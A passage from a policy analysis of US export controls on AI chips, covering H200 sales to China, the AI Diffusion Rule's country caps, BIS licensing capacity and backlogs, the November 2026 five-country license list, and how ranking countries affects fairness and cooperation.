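The Trump administration applied a version of the backfill argument to China itself. On 8 December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell H200s there, and BIS issued the licensing terms in January 2026. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best American AI chip that China could previously buy. Supporters of the sales could argue that if Huawei could supply Chinese developers anyway, refusing them the H200 would only cost Nvidia revenue and lead them to write software for Huawei's CANN instead of continuing to use Nvidia's CUDA.

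The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter asking the commerce secretary about the decision, quoted a report that White House officials had found that Huawei's large CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. But Huawei's system uses 384 chips to match Nvidia's 72, more than five times as many, and Huawei is short of chips. McGuire estimated that even with very high production, Huawei would make fewer than 5,000 of these systems by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 comparable ones from Nvidia.

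BIS capped each chip's sales to China at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this would allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could make in 2026. By Epoch AI's higher estimate of Chinese production, a million H200s would only slightly exceed Huawei's output for the year. Under either estimate, the sales would cover much of the shortage that makes Chinese companies want American chips but still leave Huawei with customers.

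McGuire objected that selling H200s to China could produce the Chinese competition abroad that critics of the caps feared. If Chinese companies could fill their own data centers with American chips, Huawei could spare Ascend chips for export, and Chinese cloud companies could offer subsidized data centers to developing countries.

The H200 sales to China also showed that a buyer's government can refuse to become dependent. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, but in early March Nvidia stopped making them while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Later that month, Nvidia said it had the approvals and would resume production. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero". By June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described Chinese suppliers as set to dominate AI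 servers in China. Beijing's push for self-reliance contributed to this, so China's experience is a poor guide to what Brazil or Thailand would do under a cap.

The decision to allow H200 sales to China is hard to reconcile with limits on friendlier countries. Selling chips to Poland carries much less military risk than selling them to China, and Poland has no Huawei of its own to promote, so it would probably stay dependent for longer. Anyone who accepts the argument for selling to China should find it more persuasive for most of the middle tier. But McGuire can consistently oppose H200 sales to China because it is a rival and still not want to restrict Poland.

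A defender of caps could reply that 50,000 H100s are enough to give a country's developers a reason to learn CUDA, and that more chips would add computing power without making the country much more dependent on American technology. That is plausible for Poland, which might never have reached its cap, but less so for the UAE, where the supplier of the next million chips could gain more influence than the supplier of the first 50,000.

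### Evidence that would test the claim

No country ever reached a cap under the AI Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence of what a buyer would do after a cap blocked its purchase. It might have bought from Huawei, rented American chips, negotiated with Washington or built a smaller data center. Huawei's offers don't show which it would have chosen, because a company looking for foreign customers will make offers with or without American limits. To find out, researchers would need records of the orders that American suppliers refused and of the Ascend chips that arrived afterward.

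The November 2026 license requirements allow a rough comparison between countries that are and aren't subject to them. If buyers in Thailand and Indonesia start receiving Huawei's Ascend chips while buyers in the Philippines and India continue to choose Nvidia, the requirements will be a likely cause. Malaysia will be harder to interpret because it was already considering Huawei two months before it joined the list. The results will also depend on Huawei's supply in 2027, when it should have more chips to sell than when BIS designed the caps.

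## Could the US government have run a worldwide licensing system?

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, it estimated that companies would send it 800 more submissions. It had handled nearly 38,000 license applications in fiscal 2023, so the increase would have been about 2 percent. BIS could probably have handled that, but it was much less able to check what buyers did with their chips afterward. By 2025 it was also deciding fewer applications and taking longer to do so, even though it had no caps to enforce.

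### One large order, step by step

If an Indian cloud company ordered 10,000 H100s, worth about $250 million, for a data center near Mumbai, the seller would start by classifying the chips. An H100 is easy to classify because it is far above the licensing threshold. A chip from an obscure designer is harder, because the factory that makes it may have to rely on the designer's claims about how powerful it is. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which required factories to vet designers and report on them. All designers would have needed BIS's approval from 13 April 2026, but BIS postponed the date that month, perhaps because approvals were running late (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

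The seller would next look for an exception, but the order is far above the small-order allowance of about 1,700 H100s, so it would need a license. For orders within the allowance, BIS relied on buyers to report their purchases honestly. CSIS's compliance analysis, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, pointed out that a company with no allowance left could get another company to buy for it, and that sellers generally can't see whether a customer passes chips on. The exception also excluded sales through distributors, so a seller would have needed a license to supply a university with 50 chips through a local dealer.

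The seller's license application would include the purchase order and the order's total TPP. BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State would review it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, any of the four can vote to refuse or to add conditions, and a large request can take many rounds of questions to the companies. If the staff disagree, they pass the dispute to more senior officials and, in theory, eventually to the president. Congress's audit office found that BIS could improve these reviews by sharing more information with the other departments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). The license would generally last one year instead of the usual four, so the seller might need an extension if construction in Mumbai ran late.

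BIS would then add 158 million TPP to India's running total, a fifth of the country's three-year cap. It counted chips when it issued a license, not on delivery, so an unused license could take up room under the cap. BIS was supposed to subtract chips that broke down or left the country, but it required regular reports of such losses only from validated operators. CSIS also expected companies to apply with preliminary purchase orders to secure a place before the cap filled up. If they later changed the quantities, BIS's total would be wrong.

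If the Indian company wanted another 60,000 chips, it would have to become a national validated end user. Officials from several departments would examine its owners, customers, suppliers and security plans. If one company owned the chips and another ran them, both would need approval. American diplomats might also have to reach an arrangement with the Indian government. BIS aimed to decide applications for universal status within 30 days, faster than its average for ordinary licenses, but it set no target for national status.

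The yearly security audit could also have caused delays. BIS accepted only assessors that the US government's cloud security program had accredited and that had already certified a provider at the program's strictest level. If too few were available, many operators could have had to wait.

The operator would also have to send BIS an inventory and a customer list each January and July, and a count of chips at every facility, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, each February and August. BIS staff would have to compare these reports with sellers' records to notice a false one.

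Finally, BIS could inspect the site and its records. Even a timely inspection can fail, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. An inspector can check the serial numbers on stickers against a list, but needs time and technical knowledge to confirm that the machines are real.

### BIS's staff and budget

GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled from fiscal 2013 to 2024, growing by $97 million, and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Most of the new money came in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent it mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for securing information technology supply chains. BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed, and had last planned its workforce across the whole bureau in 2016.

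The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked Congress for $303 million and 830 positions for fiscal 2026 (BIS, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025). Congress provided $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). In January 2026, *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) described BIS as a 500-person agency that had lost a series of longtime officials. BIS has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*).

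BIS posts export control officers abroad, and its 2026 budget request included money to more than double their number. It evidently thought it had too few even without a worldwide system. Southeast Asia would have needed them most, because the largest known smuggling cases ran through it. If 20 large data centers there each received two visits a year, and each visit took one officer two weeks, including preparation and the report, the visits would occupy about two officers full-time. BIS could afford that many, but those officers would have little time left for the front companies and warehouses that smugglers use.

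### The backlogs of 2025 and 2026

In fiscal 2023 BIS took an average of 38 days to decide an application and refused 2 percent of 37,943 applications, according to the trade news site Maritime Professional. It approved 85 percent, and companies presumably withdrew most of the rest or had them returned without a decision. BIS had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025 when Transport Topics published *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* in 2026, so the later figures come from other sources and do not all measure the same thing.

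| Source | Applications covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| BIS annual report | All, fiscal 2023 | 38 days on average |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, from Transport Topics | Members' exports to allies, first half of 2025 | 76 days on average |
| Senate Banking Committee | All, 2025 | 62 days on average |
| CSIS survey | 31 substantive responses from technology exporters | Over 180 days on average for 56 percent of respondents, over 300 for 33 percent |

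The 62-day figure is the best guide to BIS as a whole. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited it in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July 2026, and added that BIS had processed 20 percent fewer applications. The survey in CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* is much weaker evidence of a typical wait, because companies with long delays had more reason to answer and CSIS could not separate exports to allies from exports to countries of concern. The survey does suggest that some applications took far longer than the 90 days in which BIS is supposed to decide a case or refer it to the president.

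The averages allow a rough estimate of the backlog. If BIS receives 37,943 applications a year and takes 38 days to process each, about 4,000 are pending at any time. With 20 percent fewer applications and 62 days for each, about 5,200 are pending. The backlog would have grown by about 30 percent even though the number of applications fell.

Policy decisions caused some of the delay. In February 2025 officials put applications on hold while the new administration filled its political posts, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The acting head of BIS had also asked to examine many licenses himself, which created a large backlog, according to sources cited in the same publication's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). Some staff later accused Jeffrey Kessler, who took charge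 of BIS that March, of micromanaging it.

BIS then lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, a review by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, also attributes slower decisions to a long government shutdown.

Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, defended closer scrutiny, telling Congress that before the Trump administration licenses "were being rubber-stamped", even for sensitive technologies. The 2 percent refusal rate is consistent with this claim but doesn't prove it, because exporters tend not to apply when they expect a refusal. If Kessler is right, BIS would have needed longer than its 2023 average of 38 days to review large chip orders properly.

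### How much work each design would add

The number of applications understates the work, because a license for 10,000 AI chips takes much longer to review than one for a spare part. A rough comparison can start from the chips themselves. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 18 percent go to countries other than the United States and China, as in its estimate for all AI compute since 2022, that comes to about 4 million. The comparison rests on these further assumptions, most of them guesses:

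- Half of the 4 million go to the 18 allies in the top tier and half to other countries.
- A large order averages 2,500 H100-equivalents and takes 20 working days of staff time across all four departments.
- A small order takes two days.
- Under the caps, 50 validated operators take three-quarters of the chips going to the middle tier. Each needs 150 days of staff time in its first year, for approval, reports and an inspection.
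- The five countries listed in November 2026 take a million H100-equivalents a year, half of them for American-owned companies that need no license.
- Another 50 data centers need a license under the November rule because of their Chinese customers.
- Officials review 500 small orders a year under the caps, mostly from distributors, and 500 in the five listed countries.

A full-time employee works 220 days a year. The last column shows the result if disputes and questions raise the time for a large order to 60 days.

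| Design | Large orders | Small orders | Operators to approve | Full-time staff at 20 days per large order | Full-time staff at 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps with exceptions | 200 | 500 | 50 | 57 | 93 |
| License for every large order worldwide | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 145 | 436 |
| Five-country list | 250 | 500 | 0 | 27 | 73 |

On these assumptions, the caps would have needed staff equal to about a tenth of BIS's 585 funded positions. The 750 applications are close to BIS's estimate of 800 submissions, but BIS gave no breakdown, so the match is weak evidence that the assumptions are right. More than half of the work comes from the 50 operators, which would also need attention every year, whereas a license needs little once the chips have arrived.

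Licensing every large order would be the most work because it covers allies and has no approved operators, but this result depends heavily on order size. If the average order were 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same chips would arrive in 400 large orders. Reviewing these at 20 days each would take 36 staff, fewer than the 43 needed for the caps. However, the administration's March 2026 draft also provided for a simple review of small orders, and reviewing 5,000 of those would take 45 more people.

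The five-country list requires the least work over a year, but much of that work comes at once. Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have only 90 days to get a license. Chip companies reported an average wait of 76 days, so an operator would have had to apply within two weeks to get an answer in time. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule's license exceptions, apparently including the one for small orders. A Thai university may therefore need a license for a purchase it could have made without one under the caps, even though the caps sound stricter.

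### Did the exceptions save work or postpone it?

The rule's defenders point out that it was meant to leave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) few cases to decide. Companies from the 18 allies could buy without a license, and according to the rule's preamble, their sellers had to send BIS a certificate only for buyers taking about 16,000 H100s or more. With universal status, Microsoft could have built data centers in ten middle-tier countries "without additional authorizations", as BIS put it in January 2025. BIS would have reviewed the company's security once and then received notices about the sites.

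Carnegie argued that bargaining with each country would take far more officials. It cited the deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The Biden administration spent months helping to broker that deal, and Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated as they waited for licenses. Carnegie expected bargaining to require dozens of such negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. It warned that without general rules, officials might end up "exporting nothing at all".

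The Gulf licenses of 2025 partly support this prediction. Tom's Hardware reports that they required dollar-for-dollar matching investment in the United States, so officials had to negotiate each case instead of applying a standard template. The administration authorized exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but it had only a few governments to deal with.

The Microsoft and G42 delay also suggests that the AI Diffusion Rule could have caused similar delays. If BIS had required an arrangement with each host government before granting national validated status, and companies in 20 countries had wanted that status, the State and Commerce Departments might have had to negotiate 20 arrangements. The work would have fallen to the same few officials whom Carnegie thought too busy for bilateral deals. The rule's text did not make clear whether government assurances were required, so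 BIS could have avoided this problem by treating them as optional.

CSIS doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce the rule, mainly because the agency would have to track nearly every advanced chip in the world through companies' own reports. Every validated operator would produce at least four reports and a security certificate a year. A small team could read the 250 or so documents that fifty operators would produce, but checking whether they were true would take many more people.

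The defenders are therefore probably right that BIS could have issued the licenses, but CSIS's doubts about tracking are well founded. Supporters of the caps can answer that an unreliable count is better than none. A buyer who must invent customers, pass an audit and file false reports takes more risks than one who only has to place an order.

### The burden on companies

BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 29.6 minutes for an ordinary application and 1.5 hours for a submission under a license exception. Even if all 800 additional submissions had taken 1.5 hours, the total would have been only 1,200 hours. These figures can cover little more than filling in forms, and they leave out the work of meeting the conditions.

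CSIS thought the Foundry Due Diligence Rule would burden chip factories most, because they had to collect information from designers and verify it. The rule covered a much wider range of manufacturing processes than AI chips need, so a factory might be unable to export a chip with no AI use if the chip's designer could not supply reliable evidence of its performance. CSIS cited reports that TSMC had already stopped shipping some orders for packaging in China, even to companies that BIS had approved.

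To get the extra chips that national status allowed, a data-center company would have to disclose its customers to American officials and might have to reveal trade secrets. It would also have to follow American restrictions on investment in Chinese technology, even if it had no other connection to the United States. CSIS advised companies to weigh these requirements against their ties with China, their need for chips and their view of which country would lead in AI.

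Many of these costs are fixed. An operator needs compliance staff, an annual audit, and either a perimeter alarm or a round-the-clock guard patrol, whether it has 5,000 chips or 300,000. Large companies could have borne these costs more easily, while a small operator might have avoided them by remaining subject to the country cap. It would then have risked other companies using up the cap first.

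### What the delayed rescission suggests

A shortage of staff is a weak explanation for the eighteen months that BIS took to rescind the rule, because removing text from the regulations does not require inspectors or engineers. BIS could evidently write rules, since it had produced a complicated draft for worldwide licensing by March 2026. But it could not get the administration to agree on a rule, and the administration withdrew the draft.

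Reuters reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. This could mean that BIS no longer had enough experienced people to write it. Timura and Toussaint had noted in January that BIS was issuing fewer new regulations after the departures. The public quarrel between Treasury Secretary Bessent and Commerce Secretary Lutnick over chips reaching China suggests another explanation, that the White House did not trust Commerce's leaders to act. It is unclear from the drafting alone which mattered more. Either way, BIS now has to decide applications under a rule that others wrote.

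BIS set the caps only through 2027 and planned to review them every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. An administration that took eighteen months to delete a rule might easily have missed those reviews. The rule's licensing policies would then have stayed in force with outdated caps while the largest data centers kept growing. A future system could avoid this with a formula that raises the caps automatically.

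### Money, location checks and automation

Hiring enough people would be fairly cheap. BIS's 2026 budget request included $6 million for 19 positions, mostly specialized engineers, or about $316,000 each. At that rate, the estimated 57 people needed for the caps would cost $18 million a year, which is less than 8 percent of BIS's 2026 budget and about 1.4 percent of the price of 50,000 H100s. The 436 people needed in the costliest case would cost about $138 million a year, more than half of the budget.

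The current budget request would not fund a worldwide licensing system. *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, found that the 2027 increase goes almost entirely to enforcement rather than licensing support. BIS wants 290 more enforcement agents but only 38 engineers, who would also serve as witnesses in criminal cases. Lutnick told Congress that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). But agents mostly investigate after chips have shipped, and a licensing system needs people who can judge buyers beforehand. More money also would not prevent a political appointee from holding up applications.

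Chips that could prove their location would help most with inspections, because officers could visit sites whose machines had stopped reporting. But location checks would not show who was renting the chips or help a licensing officer decide whether a new company in Kuala Lumpur was a front.

Automation would have helped BIS count chips. BIS planned to receive small-order certificates by email and validated operators' reports by post, which would have made the two slow to compare. On 29 January 2025, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to exporters, announced a code for small-order shipments in the government's electronic filing system. Software could have used that code to add up each buyer's purchases and flag groups of new companies ordering just under the limit. But the filing system mainly records goods leaving the United States, and many AI chips go directly from Taiwan to their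 buyers. BIS would have needed sellers to file the same data for those shipments.

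## Is it fair to rank countries, and does it cost cooperation?

Critics of the AI Diffusion Rule usually argued both that its ranking of countries was unfair and that it harmed cooperation. Whether it was unfair depends on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted countries, while whether it harmed cooperation depends on what governments did afterward. Countries at the bottom of an unfair ranking may complain but go on helping, and even a fair ranking can drive away governments whose help the United States needs.

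### Which countries BIS left out

To join the top tier, a country needed measures against diversion and an "ecosystem" in which firms would put advanced AI to good use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described that use differently in two parts of the rule. In the part on chips, firms had to advance the security and foreign policy interests that the United States shares with its allies. In the part on model weights, activities with significant economic benefits were enough. Switzerland, Israel and India could all have made a good case under the second description, but both parts had the same list of countries. BIS did not publish its assessment of any country.

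It's hard to see how either criterion separates Poland and Portugal from Germany and Spain. All EU members apply the same regulation to exports of goods with military uses, so any difference would have to be in how national authorities enforce it. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland belonged to the main export control groups, just as Germany did. Military alliances don't explain the list either. Portugal helped found NATO and Poland joined in 1999, while Ireland, which BIS put in the top tier, never joined.

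The list looks more like a compromise among several aims, and Harithas (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance "multiple, often competing variables". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that the chip industry can't do without, and Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States. These are good reasons to keep a country friendly, and BIS could have defended them openly, but they are not evidence that a chip is safer in Ireland than in Portugal.

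### Europe's objections

On the day BIS announced the rule, two members of the European Commission objected to its limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, they appealed more to American self-interest than to fairness, writing that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

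They had reason to mention companies, because a Polish company's office in Berlin would have needed a license for an order that a German company in the same city could place without one.

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate that February, lists all 17, including Austria, the Baltic states, Greece and Romania. Members of the parliament complained that the tiers made it harder for the EU's single market to function. A truck can carry servers from Berlin to Warsaw within that market without a customs check. American law would still have required permission for the trip, but no border officer would have checked for it, so the split was also hard for BIS to enforce.

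Researchers feared that the rule would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The cap was probably high enough for the kind of machines Europe was then building. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and a similar one in Poland would have used about half the country's allowance. But in February 2025 the European Commission proposed "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If it used chips newer than the H100, a single gigafactory in Poland would have exceeded even the doubled cap.

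The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the rule could set back Poland's digitalization strategy, which runs to 2035. It expected companies from the top tier to build fewer data centers in countries like Poland, and thought those countries might have to import the most advanced models. But nearly every country, including most of the top tier, already imported them. The institute argued more convincingly that unequal access could cause quarrels within the EU when its relations with Washington were already likely to worsen.

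### When is unequal access justified?

Access to compute would be very unequal even without export rules. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted the sites where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. They found that some countries had chips suited to training models, others had chips better suited to running them, and many had none. They also argued that a state with AI compute on its territory is better placed to impose rules on AI systems. A cap may therefore reduce a government's power over AI as well as its companies' use of it.

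Countries without any such chips would have lost little under the AI Diffusion Rule, because few of them could have afforded or powered 50,000 H100s, the rule's cap. The rule mainly burdened countries rich or large enough to want more, such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates. This makes it a weak example of rich countries shutting out the poorest, but middle powers can still reasonably ask why Washington should decide how much computing power they may acquire.

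A government that adds to an existing inequality owes some justification to the countries it disadvantages. It should base its criteria on the risk it wants to reduce and publish enough evidence for others to check how it applied them. It should also treat similar cases alike, give countries a way to improve their standing, and offer something to those that accept limits. These conditions have no legal force, but most people would expect a bank that grades borrowers or a school that ranks applicants to meet them.

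The five-country list of November 2026 uses a more relevant criterion than the 2025 tiers did. BIS chose the five countries for their risk of diversion, the problem the license requirement is supposed to solve. In 2025 it put Malaysia and Portugal in the same tier, with the same cap, although the largest known smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia. Defenders of the tiers could answer that the caps also served to keep the largest clusters in allied countries, but that explains a limit on Malaysia better than one on Portugal, which is an ally.

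The 2026 exemption for American-owned companies is only partly relevant. An American owner must answer to American courts, but the Super Micro case shows that an American company's own checks can fail. The case is weak evidence against American data center operators, though, because Super Micro sold servers and did not run the data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published very little evidence either time. Its 2026 rule described the risk of diversion in the five countries as "higher-than-normal" in one passage and "unacceptable" in another. These are different standards, since many countries could have an above-average risk that officials would still accept. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objected that being a busy trading or technology center does not show that a country tolerates smuggling.

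Brazil has the most reason to complain about this. *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (Lucas, 2026) reported that it is the only Latin American country on the list. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) noted that BIS never explained why, and suggested that the likeliest reason was a large data center planned by TikTok and under construction at the port of Pecém. If that guess is right, BIS listed a country of more than 200 million people because of one project. BIS's control on renting chips to Chinese companies already applied in Brazil, but it exempts recommender systems, which are TikTok's main use for AI chips. A license requirement for Brazil lets officials review such a project anyway, but they could have required a license for that site alone.

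The list also affects buyers who have nothing to do with China. In *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, Queiroz (2026) warned that the rule could affect a supercomputer the Brazilian government wants to buy and private data centers it is encouraging through a program called Redata. Queiroz added that Washington can approve each sale, so the rule is not an embargo. But a government may resent having to ask another government's permission to buy a research computer, even if the answer is yes.

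BIS treated countries inconsistently in both 2025 and 2026. The uniform cap in 2025 gave very different countries the same limit, which came to one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg. The 2026 list separates countries without a clear basis. It omits India, although C4ADS found restricted chips passing through India on their way to China, and includes Brazil, which has had no major public case of diversion. The rule also divides companies within each listed country. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier market in Singapore, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt and local operators need licenses. A Japanese operator there also needs a license, although BIS had put Japan, an ally, in the top tier.

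Countries had hardly any way to move up. In 2025 the most a middle-tier government could get was a doubled cap. A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could prompt talks about doubling it by naming foreign officials for Washington to contact in its license application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officially listed the countries in each group in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), which still had none under the higher cap in late February. BIS offered no way into the top tier, and Carnegie wanted one added. In its summary of the 2026 rule, BIS explained how the commerce secretary can add countries to the list but mentioned no conditions for removing one. Governments can at least object formally by submitting comments to BIS until 19 January 2027.

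The middle tier got little in return in 2025. Most of these countries could buy unlimited chips the week before the rule, so the small-order exception and the cap gave them only part of what they already had. Validated status was a better offer, because a company could buy more chips if it accepted stricter security. In 2026 BIS offered the listed governments nothing comparable and only threatened to penalize those that tolerate evasion.

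### The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, also divides countries into unequal groups. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. About 190 countries have joined, so an unequal system can win wide acceptance.

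| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| How a country enters the system | It signs and ratifies the treaty | BIS assigns it to a group |
| What the lower group gives up | Nuclear weapons | Chips above a limit |
| What the upper group owes | Help with civilian nuclear power, and talks on disarmament | Certificates about where its chips go and who rents them |
| Who inspects | The International Atomic Energy Agency | BIS and the assessors it accepts |
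| How a country leaves | With three months' notice | It cannot, if it wants American chips |

The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material is strongest for the technology itself. Both have civilian and military uses, both are hard to make, and a few countries control most of the supply of each. Validated status also resembled the nuclear bargain because it offered access to a sensitive technology in exchange for inspection.

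But the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids a weapon, while the caps limited an ordinary input to business and science. A country without nuclear weapons may build as many power reactors as it likes if inspectors can account for the fuel, and Japan had more than fifty. The AI Diffusion Rule capped a middle-tier country's chips even if it used all of them to run hospital software. BIS had a practical reason for limiting chips regardless of their use. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, but a chip training a dangerous model looks the same as one sorting X-rays.

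The larger difference is that countries consented to the treaty, partly because their neighbors would give up nuclear weapons too. A cap on Portugal would have given Poland no such assurance. BIS could have argued that everyone benefits when fewer people can train models that help make biological weapons, since an epidemic would spread across borders. It mentioned that danger but justified the controls on the grounds of American national security and leadership, which gave other governments little reason to think the rule protected them.

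The treaty's history also shows how an unequal system can weaken cooperation. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and went on to test nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel never joined either. Many members complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept their promise to work toward disarmament. The countries most able to build what the system denies them are also the most likely to stay outside it. Few countries outside the top tier and China could soon build the AI chips a ranking would deny them, so in the short term Washington could risk more resentment than the nuclear powers could.

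### How the four Southeast Asian governments replied

Malaysia's reply changed within two weeks. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that data centers should comply with the US rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The industry had attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021, so Malaysia had a lot to lose from a dispute. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington formally sent it the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked the United States to clarify how licensing would work and what services data centers could still sell to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). On 19 November a deputy minister promised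 that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept the rule for American firms but not restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This concedes little, because BIS had already exempted American-owned companies from the new license requirement for Malaysia. The requirement mainly burdens Malaysian, Chinese and other non-American operators. Anwar can't make BIS grant them licenses, but his government decides how hard its officials look for chips that arrived without one.

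Singapore said it was studying the rule and consulting affected companies. It asked Washington about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, which would give them some of the freedom that American companies have. It said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, but it promised to act only against companies that broke Singapore's own laws. Garekar also reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests. The ministry particularly wanted help with Super Micro.

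Thailand's reply was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a transit point for American chips bound for China, and promised to "more closely scrutinize these companies, especially data centers", as Ang reports. Indonesia said only that it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect their operations and investment.

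### What cooperation was lost

None of these four governments refused to help. Thailand and Malaysia promised more checks, which suggests that a public listing can produce cooperation as well as resentment. But some of the cooperation came before the listing. Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in the year in an inquiry that the FBI requested. Malaysia's trade ministry announced on 13 November, three days before BIS released the rule, that it was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. The listing could not have caused this earlier work, although expectations of new controls may have encouraged it.

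The 2025 tiers provide even less evidence of lost cooperation. The Europeans who objected did not threaten to withhold help, and Virkkunen and Šefčovič said they looked forward to working with the next administration. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS gave up the rule four months later, amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Governments therefore had little time to retaliate and good reason to wait. Those four months don't show how Poland or India would have behaved after three years under a cap.

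Purchases and public spending suggest some hedging, but no break with the United States. The Gulf states kept pressing for Nvidia chips, and Malaysia gained one of the largest known AI computing sites outside the United States while considering Huawei for a government project. The EU's gigafactory plan was partly a bid for independence, but data centers funded by European governments can still run on American chips. The EU also wanted the gigafactories for economic reasons, so the spending doesn't measure how much offense the tiers caused.

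Any loss of cooperation may be harder to observe. A government afraid of import restrictions will send letters to data centers and announce reviews, because Washington can see those. It may be slower to volunteer that its customs officers missed a shipment. A ranking based on diversion could make this worse, because a country that investigates will find more smuggling than one that doesn't. If BIS counts those discoveries against the country, other governments will learn to investigate less carefully.

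The replies also suggest that the United States cooperated too little. Singapore wanted help with an investigation, and The News International reported that Malaysia wanted the names of chip importers. Washington could have shared more information with both governments under any tier system or none.

### Does ranking reward good conduct?

Defenders of tiers reply that every export control discriminates. An official who approves a sale to Warsaw and refuses one to Kuala Lumpur has ranked two buyers, even if no list of countries exists. Private deals also discriminate, favoring governments that can offer large investments. With a published ranking, a country can at least see where it stands and argue that officials made a mistake. This is a good answer to anyone who objects to all unequal treatment, but it doesn't justify any particular ranking. Because BIS said nothing about its evidence,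 Poland and Brazil had little to argue against.

The defenders also claim that ranking encourages countries to behave better. This works only if better conduct leads to a better rank. In 2025 even perfect enforcement would not have moved Portugal into the top tier. The 2026 list gives unlisted countries such as India and the Philippines a reason to police their chip trade, provided they know what BIS expects of them.

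Malaysia's experience may make other countries doubt that their efforts will be rewarded. Malaysia introduced permits for American AI chips in 2025 and intercepted a shipment of servers in October 2026, but BIS put it on the list a month later. Officials may have concluded that too many chips were still getting through, which the trade figures make plausible. But they have not told Malaysia, or anyone else, how far smuggling would have had to fall to keep the country off the list.

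## Can one country govern AI chips alone?

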